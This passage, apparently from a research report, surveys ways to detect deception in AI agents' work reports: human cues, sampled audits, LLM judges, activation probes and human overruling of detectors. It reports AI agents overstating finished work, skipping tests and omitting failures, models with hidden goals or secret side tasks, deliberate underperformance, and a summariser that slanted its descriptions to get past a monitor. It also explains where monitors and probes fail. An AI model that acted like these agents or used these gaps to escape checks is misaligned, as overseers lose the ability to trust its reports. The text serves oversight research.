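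Even when the researchers asked only for a paraphrase, without mentioning deception, the classifier labeled 35.4% of the rewritten deceptive stories as truthful. They had chosen stories that the classifier was confident about, so its confidence would be likely to drop somewhat after any change. Still, a detector trained on human lies could be unreliable on anything a language model has written, because the model may produce wording that the detector classifies as truthful. The study tested only one language model and one classifier, so it can't establish how general the problem is.

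### Contradictions and implausible claims

Liars contradict themselves more often than truth-tellers because they have to remember an invented story. Bogaard and colleagues list contradictions among ten verbal cues with good support in earlier research. People recognised only two of the ten, contradictions and lack of coherence, and 76% said that liars contradict themselves more.

A language model can reread its earlier answers while they remain in the text it is working from, so it may keep a story consistent more easily than a person can. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent. Honest AI systems can also contradict themselves, for instance when they lose track of what they did during a long task. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to check an AI's work, but it is weaker evidence of deception than it would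 be in a person.

A small misstatement creates fewer opportunities for contradiction than a claim that involves more invented work, which might include an impossible timing or refer to a missing file.

Implausibility carries over to AI systems as a cue because it depends on what the reader knows, not on the speaker's body or memory. The research on false news suggests it can be a strong cue, but it doesn't help readers detect low-grade deception, which is plausible by definition.

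### Motive and situation

An obvious motive makes deception more likely, because people rarely lie without a reason. But honest people often have the same motives as liars. A job applicant who led a project has as much reason to say so as one who didn't.

If training has rewarded an AI agent for seeming successful, that pressure is present in every report, but differences in the situation can still help a monitor decide what to check. Greenblatt's agents tended to skip hard parts where failure would not show, so a monitor could check those parts first.

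This can help with small misstatements because it doesn't require the report to look suspicious. Suppose two of the 40 tests need a server that is awkward to set up. A monitor who knows this can check those two results even if the report reads like any other. The monitor would miss an overstatement about an easy test, so random checks are still useful.

### Questions that bring out a difference

People detect lies much better when they can check an answer against what they know about the situation. If someone claims to have spent the evening at a restaurant, its opening hours can be more informative than the person's tone. Levine describes an airport trial that compared this approach with one based on signs of nervousness. Security agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of mock passengers with false stories, while those trained to question passengers about the content of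 their answers caught two-thirds. These hit rates don't measure false alarms, but no airport could stop two-thirds of all its passengers, so the gap probably reflects a better ability to tell false stories from true ones and not just more accusations.

A question is diagnostic if honest and dishonest people tend to answer it differently. In *Diagnostic Utility* (2014), Levine, Blair and Clare found that diagnostic questions could reliably raise accuracy at detecting lies above 70%, for both students and experienced judges. In their final experiment, changing the questions moved accuracy from 32%, which is worse than guessing, to 73%.

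A monitor could make the same mistake with an AI agent. Suppose the monitor asks, "Are you completely confident that everything works?" An honest agent might mention a few doubts, while one that oversells its work says yes. If the monitor takes confidence as a sign of honesty, they will trust the wrong agent. It would be better to ask for the result of each test, because honest and dishonest answers should differ and the monitor can check either against the log.

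Skilled questioners can detect lies with high accuracy. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports that one expert correctly judged all 33 people he interviewed. The 136 students who watched recordings of these interviews were right 79.1% of the time. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right in 97.8% of them, and non-experts who watched recordings of them were right 93.6% of the time, according to ScienceBlog.

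The viewers asked no questions themselves, so the experts' questioning must have brought out information that even untrained people could use, possibly including confessions. ScienceBlog notes that earlier studies either gave experts a fixed script or did not let them seek confessions, whereas these experts had more freedom. Near-perfect accuracy is therefore a poor guide to cases where the speaker keeps denying everything.

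Questioning works especially well when the interviewer has evidence that the speaker doesn't know about. Suppose a camera recorded someone entering an office. A guilty person who sees the recording first can invent an innocent reason for the visit. If the interviewer instead starts by asking where the person was, a liar may deny going there and contradict the recording. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports 85% accuracy with this approach, compared with up to 77% for expert questioning.

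Suppose an agent reports 40 test results, but the log contains only 38. A monitor who reads the log knows that the report is false. To help establish why, the monitor can ask the agent which tests ran without revealing what the log shows. If the agent checks the log and corrects itself, it may have made an honest mistake, but if it checks the log and then invents two results, deception is much more likely.

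Outside evidence is the strongest cue to carry over from people to AI systems. It may work even better with AI systems, because software can record every command an agent runs. It can also reveal a small misstatement as clearly as a large one, provided someone checks the relevant fact. But the agent must not control the record, because a log it can edit is closer to a second statement from the agent than to independent evidence.

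### Why an AI may admit what a human liar would deny

A human liar usually remembers lying and has a reason to keep doing so, such as avoiding punishment or embarrassment. An AI agent may have no comparable reason to defend an earlier report. It writes the report and answers a follow-up question in response to separate requests. Training might have encouraged it both to make finished work sound successful and to answer direct questions honestly. If so, it could overstate its work in the report and admit this when asked a moment later.

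This would explain why Greenblatt's agents typically admitted unfinished work as soon as he asked. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Gemini also disclosed the file of zeros it had planted when questioned, so models sometimes admit even to deception that looks deliberate.

Direct accusations did not help RogueAI's players, perhaps because the suspects had instructions to keep their roles secret, which gave the liar a reason to deny everything. Follow-up questions are therefore most promising when an agent habitually oversells, and least reliable when admitting a lie would defeat its goal.

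An agent might also admit to something it did not do. A model that tends to agree with users could apologize when accused, even if its work was complete. The value of an admission as evidence therefore depends on how often honest agents also admit to deception. Suppose 2% of reports are deceptive and 80% of the agents behind them admit it when asked. The table uses two invented rates of false admission.

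| Honest agents that wrongly admit a problem | Likelihood ratio of an admission | Chance that an admission comes from a deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 14% |
| 40% | 2 | 4% |

Greenblatt reports no figures for false admissions, and RogueAI did not measure them. A monitor can reduce false admissions by asking for something specific, such as "List each test and its result." That request doesn't suggest an answer, and the monitor can check the reply against the log. Asking "Did you mislead me?" invites a denial or an apology, neither of which is easy to check.

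Asking such a question after every task would take little effort, but the answers could become less useful over time. If developers reward reassuring answers, agents could learn to oversell when answering too. Greenblatt's agents sometimes confirmed that they had completed a checklist when they had not.

### The cues compared

In the table, "small misstatement" means a report that all 40 tests passed when two never ran.

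| Cue family | Why it works in people | Strength in people | Would an AI system show it? | Would a small misstatement show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness and body language | Fear or guilt affects the body | Mostly near zero; 0.21 for pitch | Not in writing | No |
| Amount of detail | Inventing details is harder than remembering them | d of about 0.3 to 0.55 | Unreliable, because models produce detail easily | Rarely, because most of the work is real |
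| Hesitation and mental effort | A liar has more to think about | Near zero for pauses; 0.30 for sounding uncertain | Hedging did in RogueAI, but may not elsewhere | Probably not; the honest report may hedge more |
| Contradiction between answers | Invented stories are hard to keep straight | Good support, but people contradict themselves honestly too | Sometimes, including through honest error | Only if another statement gives the correct count |
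| Implausibility | False claims may conflict with what the listener knows | Strong when the listener knows the subject | Yes | No, if it fits what the monitor expects |
| Motive and situation | People usually lie for a reason | Depends on whether honest people share the motive | Yes, mainly through which tasks are hard to check | Yes, as a guide to what to check |
| Agreement with outside evidence | A false claim can conflict with a record | Up to 85% accuracy when interviewers withhold evidence | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the record | Yes, if someone checks the two tests |

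## Can repeated checks or automated detectors catch what one reader misses?

A monitor who opens the log can see that only 38 of 40 tests ran, but few monitors have time to open every log. They could thoroughly check a random sample of reports, ask several people to read each report, or use software to flag suspicious ones. Repeated checks help a great deal if each one is reliable, but very little otherwise.

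### Checking a random sample

Suppose 2% of an agent's reports are deceptive, and comparing a report with the evidence always reveals the deception. Each randomly chosen report has a 98% chance of being honest, so the chance of finding at least one deceptive report in n checks is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

A monitor who finds nothing in 149 checks can be fairly confident that the rate of detectable deception is below 2%, because a higher rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

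The calculation assumes that one deceptive report doesn't make another more likely, and that the checks never fail. If a check caught only 60% of deceptive reports, the monitor would need 249 checks. Knowing which reports to check helps more. If the agent oversold mainly on difficult jobs, and 10% of its reports on those jobs were deceptive, checking 29 of those reports would be enough.

By checking a sample of reports, a monitor learns more about the agent than about particular reports. If 200 of 10,000 reports are deceptive, 149 checks will uncover about three of them and leave the rest undetected.

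### Asking more people to read

Now suppose that readers have only their impressions. In the laboratory studies described earlier, judges flagged 47% of lies and 39% of truths. If the same rates applied to an agent's reports, readers would flag 39% of them when all were honest. With 2% deceptive, they would flag

(0.02 × 0.47) + (0.98 × 0.39) = 0.3916

The difference is 0.16 percentage points. A one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive would need about 575,000 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That figure assumes the monitor knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If the monitor had to estimate the rate from reports known to be honest, the test would need about 1.15 million judgments of those reports and another 1.15 million of the reports being tested. If readers became very slightly more suspicious for some unrelated reason, the result would look like deception.

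Asking many people to judge the same report helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Some speakers seem honest to almost everyone, so a false statement that fools one reader will probably fool the next. If errors were independent, about 234 readers could together catch 80% of deceptive reports while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. Extra readers add nothing when an honest report would use the same words. A second reader is more useful if they look at different evidence, such as the log or the original request.

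### When there is nothing to check against

A log can show whether a test ran, but not whether a literature review weighs the evidence fairly or a line of research is promising. Greenblatt expected misleading reports to persist on tasks like these.

A report can mislead without an obvious falsehood, as an example from Smith and colleagues shows. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model used the summaries to decide who got a loan. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell, without further investigation, whether this was planned deception or a learned reflex.

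An auditor who compared one of these summaries with its application might find nothing wrong. Comparing many summaries of similar applicants could still reveal that the tone varied with nationality. That method isn't available for one-off judgments, which have no similar cases to compare.

### Language models as judges of people

A language model could read every report, but early results on truth bias were discouraging. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People judged 59% to 64% of statements to be true, depending on the condition, while the models judged 67% to 99% to be true. When nobody asked GPT-4 about honesty, it did not flag any deception, much like a person in the truth-default.

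Those models are long out of date, and later work found that the bias can go the other way. Markowitz and Levine ran 12 studies in which an AI model judged recordings of people. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of them the model identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, which means it called about four out of five honest people liars. Its d′ is about 0.21, close to the human average of 0.24. When people talked about their friends, the model tended to believe them instead.

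The later *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether giving a language model research on deception helps it detect lies. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 700 statements by people, such as hotel reviews and court testimony. Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception, and half the prompts also included relevant passages from that theory's main publications. The passages did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without.

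The choice of theory had a small effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a very large effect on bias. Models given the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, judged 32% of statements to be true, compared with 88% for models given truth-default theory. So the theories mostly changed how readily the models judged statements to be lies, much as a warning does with people. Asking a model to reason step by step may have the same effect, as it did in the experiment by Velutharambath and colleagues.

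The averages hide large differences between kinds of statement. On interviews with students who denied cheating, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73%, depending on the theory. Markowitz and Levine also describe earlier work in which GPT-4o was nearly 80% accurate on court testimony but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews. A good score on one kind of statement is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge another.

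### Language models as judges of AI

Models can do much better when they judge other AI systems. Researchers usually report these results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The human average, a d′ of 0.24, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57.

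Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic. They first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure, such as a threat of shutdown. If the answers conflicted, another model checked whether the second answer was a lie.

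They then trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to answer questions about whether they had lied, and compared them with a larger model without this training.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gemma before training | about 0.60 |
| Gemma after training, on the types of lie it trained on | 0.95 |
| Gemma after training, on new types of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, simply asked whether there was a lie | 0.98–0.99 |

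The trained detectors seem to have learned what lies looked like in particular settings. A detector trained on one false claim of inability could recognise another, but detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. Models also judged more accurately when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves.

The near-perfect scores for simply asking warrant some caution because some of the conversations contained explicit instructions to lie, which gave the answer away to anyone who read them. The labels were also uncertain, since checking changed about a quarter of them.

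A contest in July 2026 helps explain why a model can detect deception so well by reading. Nineteen teams built lie detectors, some using only the conversation and others also using the suspect model's internal workings. A team from the research group EleutherAI had a small model answer each question itself, list the claims in the suspect's reply, and then decide whether the reply was deceptive. This method reached an AUC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised it only to 0.945.

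Many lies in the teams' practice data, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country, contradicted general knowledge. A judge with some knowledge of geography can catch this lie without any insight into the suspect. The organisers' simpler judge averaged 0.96 on one of the two leaderboard datasets and 0.56 on the other.

The EleutherAI team also tested whether AI judges could detect lies when the wording of the reply offered no clues. They chose 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer. This reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three AI judges still reached AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Predicting lies only from whether the judge could answer the question gave an AUC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using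 their own ability to answer a question to infer whether the model was likely to be able to answer it.

This again relies on prior plausibility, which works for trivia because language models learn from much the same text. But a judge can't use general knowledge to determine whether two particular tests ran this morning. If the log is in the conversation, the judge can compare it with the report, probably more patiently than a person would. Without the log, the judge has only the report, and Greenblatt found that an agent's write-up sometimes convinced AI reviewers that the agent had achieved things it had not.

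### Reading a model's internal states

A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers while a model lies and while it tells the truth, then look for a pattern that separates the two. The simplest detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score.

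A detector that reads a model's activations might distinguish even two reports with the same wording, because the activations may differ if one model believes what it is writing and the other doesn't.

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of several types of AI lie, to show that early probes often failed on types absent from their training data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested more probes on four of its datasets in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. The table compares a linear probe trained on other lies with one that was trained on half of the dataset being tested and used the model's response to a follow-up question.

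| What the model lied about | AUC, trained on other lies | AUC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Its own nature, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knew something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations contained usable information about each kind of lie, but a pattern learned from one kind could be useless or reversed for another. An AUC of 0.13 means that, given a randomly chosen lie and honest answer, the probe scored the honest answer as more likely to be deceptive about 87% of the time.

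Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes separately on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. None of the three was consistently the best training data, and combining them was never best. The test datasets contained other kinds of lie, so these results don't show how easily a probe can detect an exaggeration or an omission.

One reason for the reversals is that probes can learn something that merely accompanies honesty in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on questions such as "What is 7+6?", with an instruction to answer in square brackets. They compared correct answers in the wrong type of bracket with incorrect answers in square brackets. All but one of the probes tended to rate the incorrect answers as more truthful, so they seem to have learned to recognise whether the model followed instructions.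 The remaining probe gave reversed results on other tests.

If a probe like that monitored a coding agent, it might give a high honesty score to a false report that followed the requested format perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this problem by training a probe on examples that instructed the model to answer incorrectly. The probe passed all their tests, but they had designed it with those tests in mind and expect other false signals to remain.

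### More data and larger models

Better training data seems to fix much of this. For *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of them containing a falsehood the model had reason to disbelieve. They trained several kinds of probe, including some that combine information across many words and stages of the model's processing.

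Researchers tested probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work. After each action, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks. The strongest language models that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

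Those figures are close, but the probes had a clearer advantage when false alarms had to be rare. With thresholds set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. Probes are also much cheaper to run, and their performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

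In one test, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal, which researchers had trained into only one of them. Their denials looked the same, so a reader could only have guessed which model was lying, but a probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995.

This is close to the problem of the 40 tests, but the model with the hidden goal had, in some sense, the information that its denial was false. An agent that lost track of two skipped tests may not have that information when it writes its report, and an agent that writes "all tests passed" from habit may not use the information even if it has it.

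In another experiment in *Telling FIBS*, researchers trained a model to secretly steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. A probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and his co-authors suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. If so, a detector that depends on what the model believes at that moment would have little to find.

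### What lie detectors leave out

These detectors target false assertions that the model disbelieves. Hollinsworth and his co-authors explicitly exclude statements that are misleading but true, and Hopkins and colleagues warn that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. If two checks never ran, a report that "no check failed" contains no falsehood for such a detector to find, and neither does a report that leaves out the two checks.

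The EleutherAI team considers this a major gap in current tests, since agents on long tasks may mislead through omission or slanted reporting without making a clearly false claim. Much of Greenblatt's complaint was about this kind of reporting. The phrase "additive approach," for example, accurately described work that had not achieved its purpose.

Asking an agent about its work can turn some omissions into assertions that a probe can score, provided that the agent has kept track of what it did. The secret side tasks in *Telling FIBS* were actions, not statements, and the probes could score them only because the added question called for an answer that would be false. A monitor could similarly ask "Did all 40 tests run?" and have a probe score the answer "yes".

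The monitor still has to think of the question. On one of the two sets of tasks, which took agents many steps, general questions produced too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. A monitor who suspects that tests were skipped can ask about that directly, but can also check the log. The method is more useful where no log exists, or where software can ask a standard list of questions about every report.

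### False alarms when the data change

Even a small false-alarm rate is a problem when most reports are honest. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps, and errors on different steps are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Errors within one job probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but *Telling FIBS* lists false positives as a likely problem in real use.

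The false-alarm rate can also rise steeply when a detector meets unfamiliar material. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained some probes on one dataset and others on different datasets, then set them all to catch 90% of the deceptive answers in the first. The last column below adds the share of flagged answers that would be deceptive if 2% of all answers were.

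| Model | Probe's training data | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same dataset | 0.3% | 86% |
| Llama | Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 33% to 12% |
| Qwen | Same dataset | 1.9% | 49% |
| Qwen | Other datasets | 43% to 67% | 4% to 3% |

A company would therefore have to measure false alarms on its own agents' honest work, and again when the work or the model changed. If developers use a detector's results in training, the model may learn either to be honest or to evade the detector.

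### When people overrule the detector

Organisations often want a person to make the final decision, but this can make decisions less accurate than a good detector's verdicts alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people each judged ten written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. Half the accounts contained lies, often within a largely true story. Beside each account, participants saw a verdict and confidence level from a fictitious AI lie detector, whose accuracy the experimenters had set at either 54% or 89%.

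The more accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, but people who used it reached only 0.76. People who used the less accurate detector scored 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's 0.54 on its own.

Participants resisted the detector's accusations more than its "truthful" verdicts. On a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), they raised the detector's score by an average of 19 points when it judged a statement to be a lie, but lowered it by an average of only 5 points when it judged a statement to be truthful. They also departed further from an accusation when the detector was more confident.

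Some of that last effect follows from the scale, because a verdict close to 0 leaves room to move in only one direction. But the scale can't be the whole explanation, because people's corrections did not grow in the same way when the detector was confident that a statement was honest. The researchers suggest that people also presume others are honest and want to avoid the social consequences of calling someone a liar. People who thought they were better than the detector also tended to depart from its verdicts more.

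Such reluctance would have been reasonable if lies had been rare. If 2% of statements are lies, a detector that correctly identifies 89% of lies and 89% of truths is right in only 14% of its accusations. Participants knew that the accounts included both truths and lies, but the instructions did not say that half were deceptive. Participants may have assumed that lies were rare, as is sensible in everyday life.

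It is unclear whether people would be as reluctant to accuse an AI agent, which has no feelings to hurt and no reputation to defend in person. Whether people choose to consult a detector may also matter. In an experiment described in the same paper, people who had asked to see a detector's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw it automatically.

A monitor with access to logs can use a detector to choose which reports to check fully, then rely on the evidence to judge which are deceptive. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are deceptive. Ten contain a statement the agent disbelieves, and ten mislead using only true statements. A detector flags 90% of the first group and 1% of all other reports, including those that mislead with true statements. It flags about 19 reports, and full checks of those uncover nine of the 20 deceptive ones. Checking 19 reports at random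 would probably uncover none.

About 11 of the 981 reports that the detector did not flag are deceptive, and nearly all of these are misleading truths. The monitor would need to check about 235 of the unflagged reports at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one deceptive report. A monitor who checked only the flagged reports would miss all of these and would probably conclude that the detector was catching almost everything.
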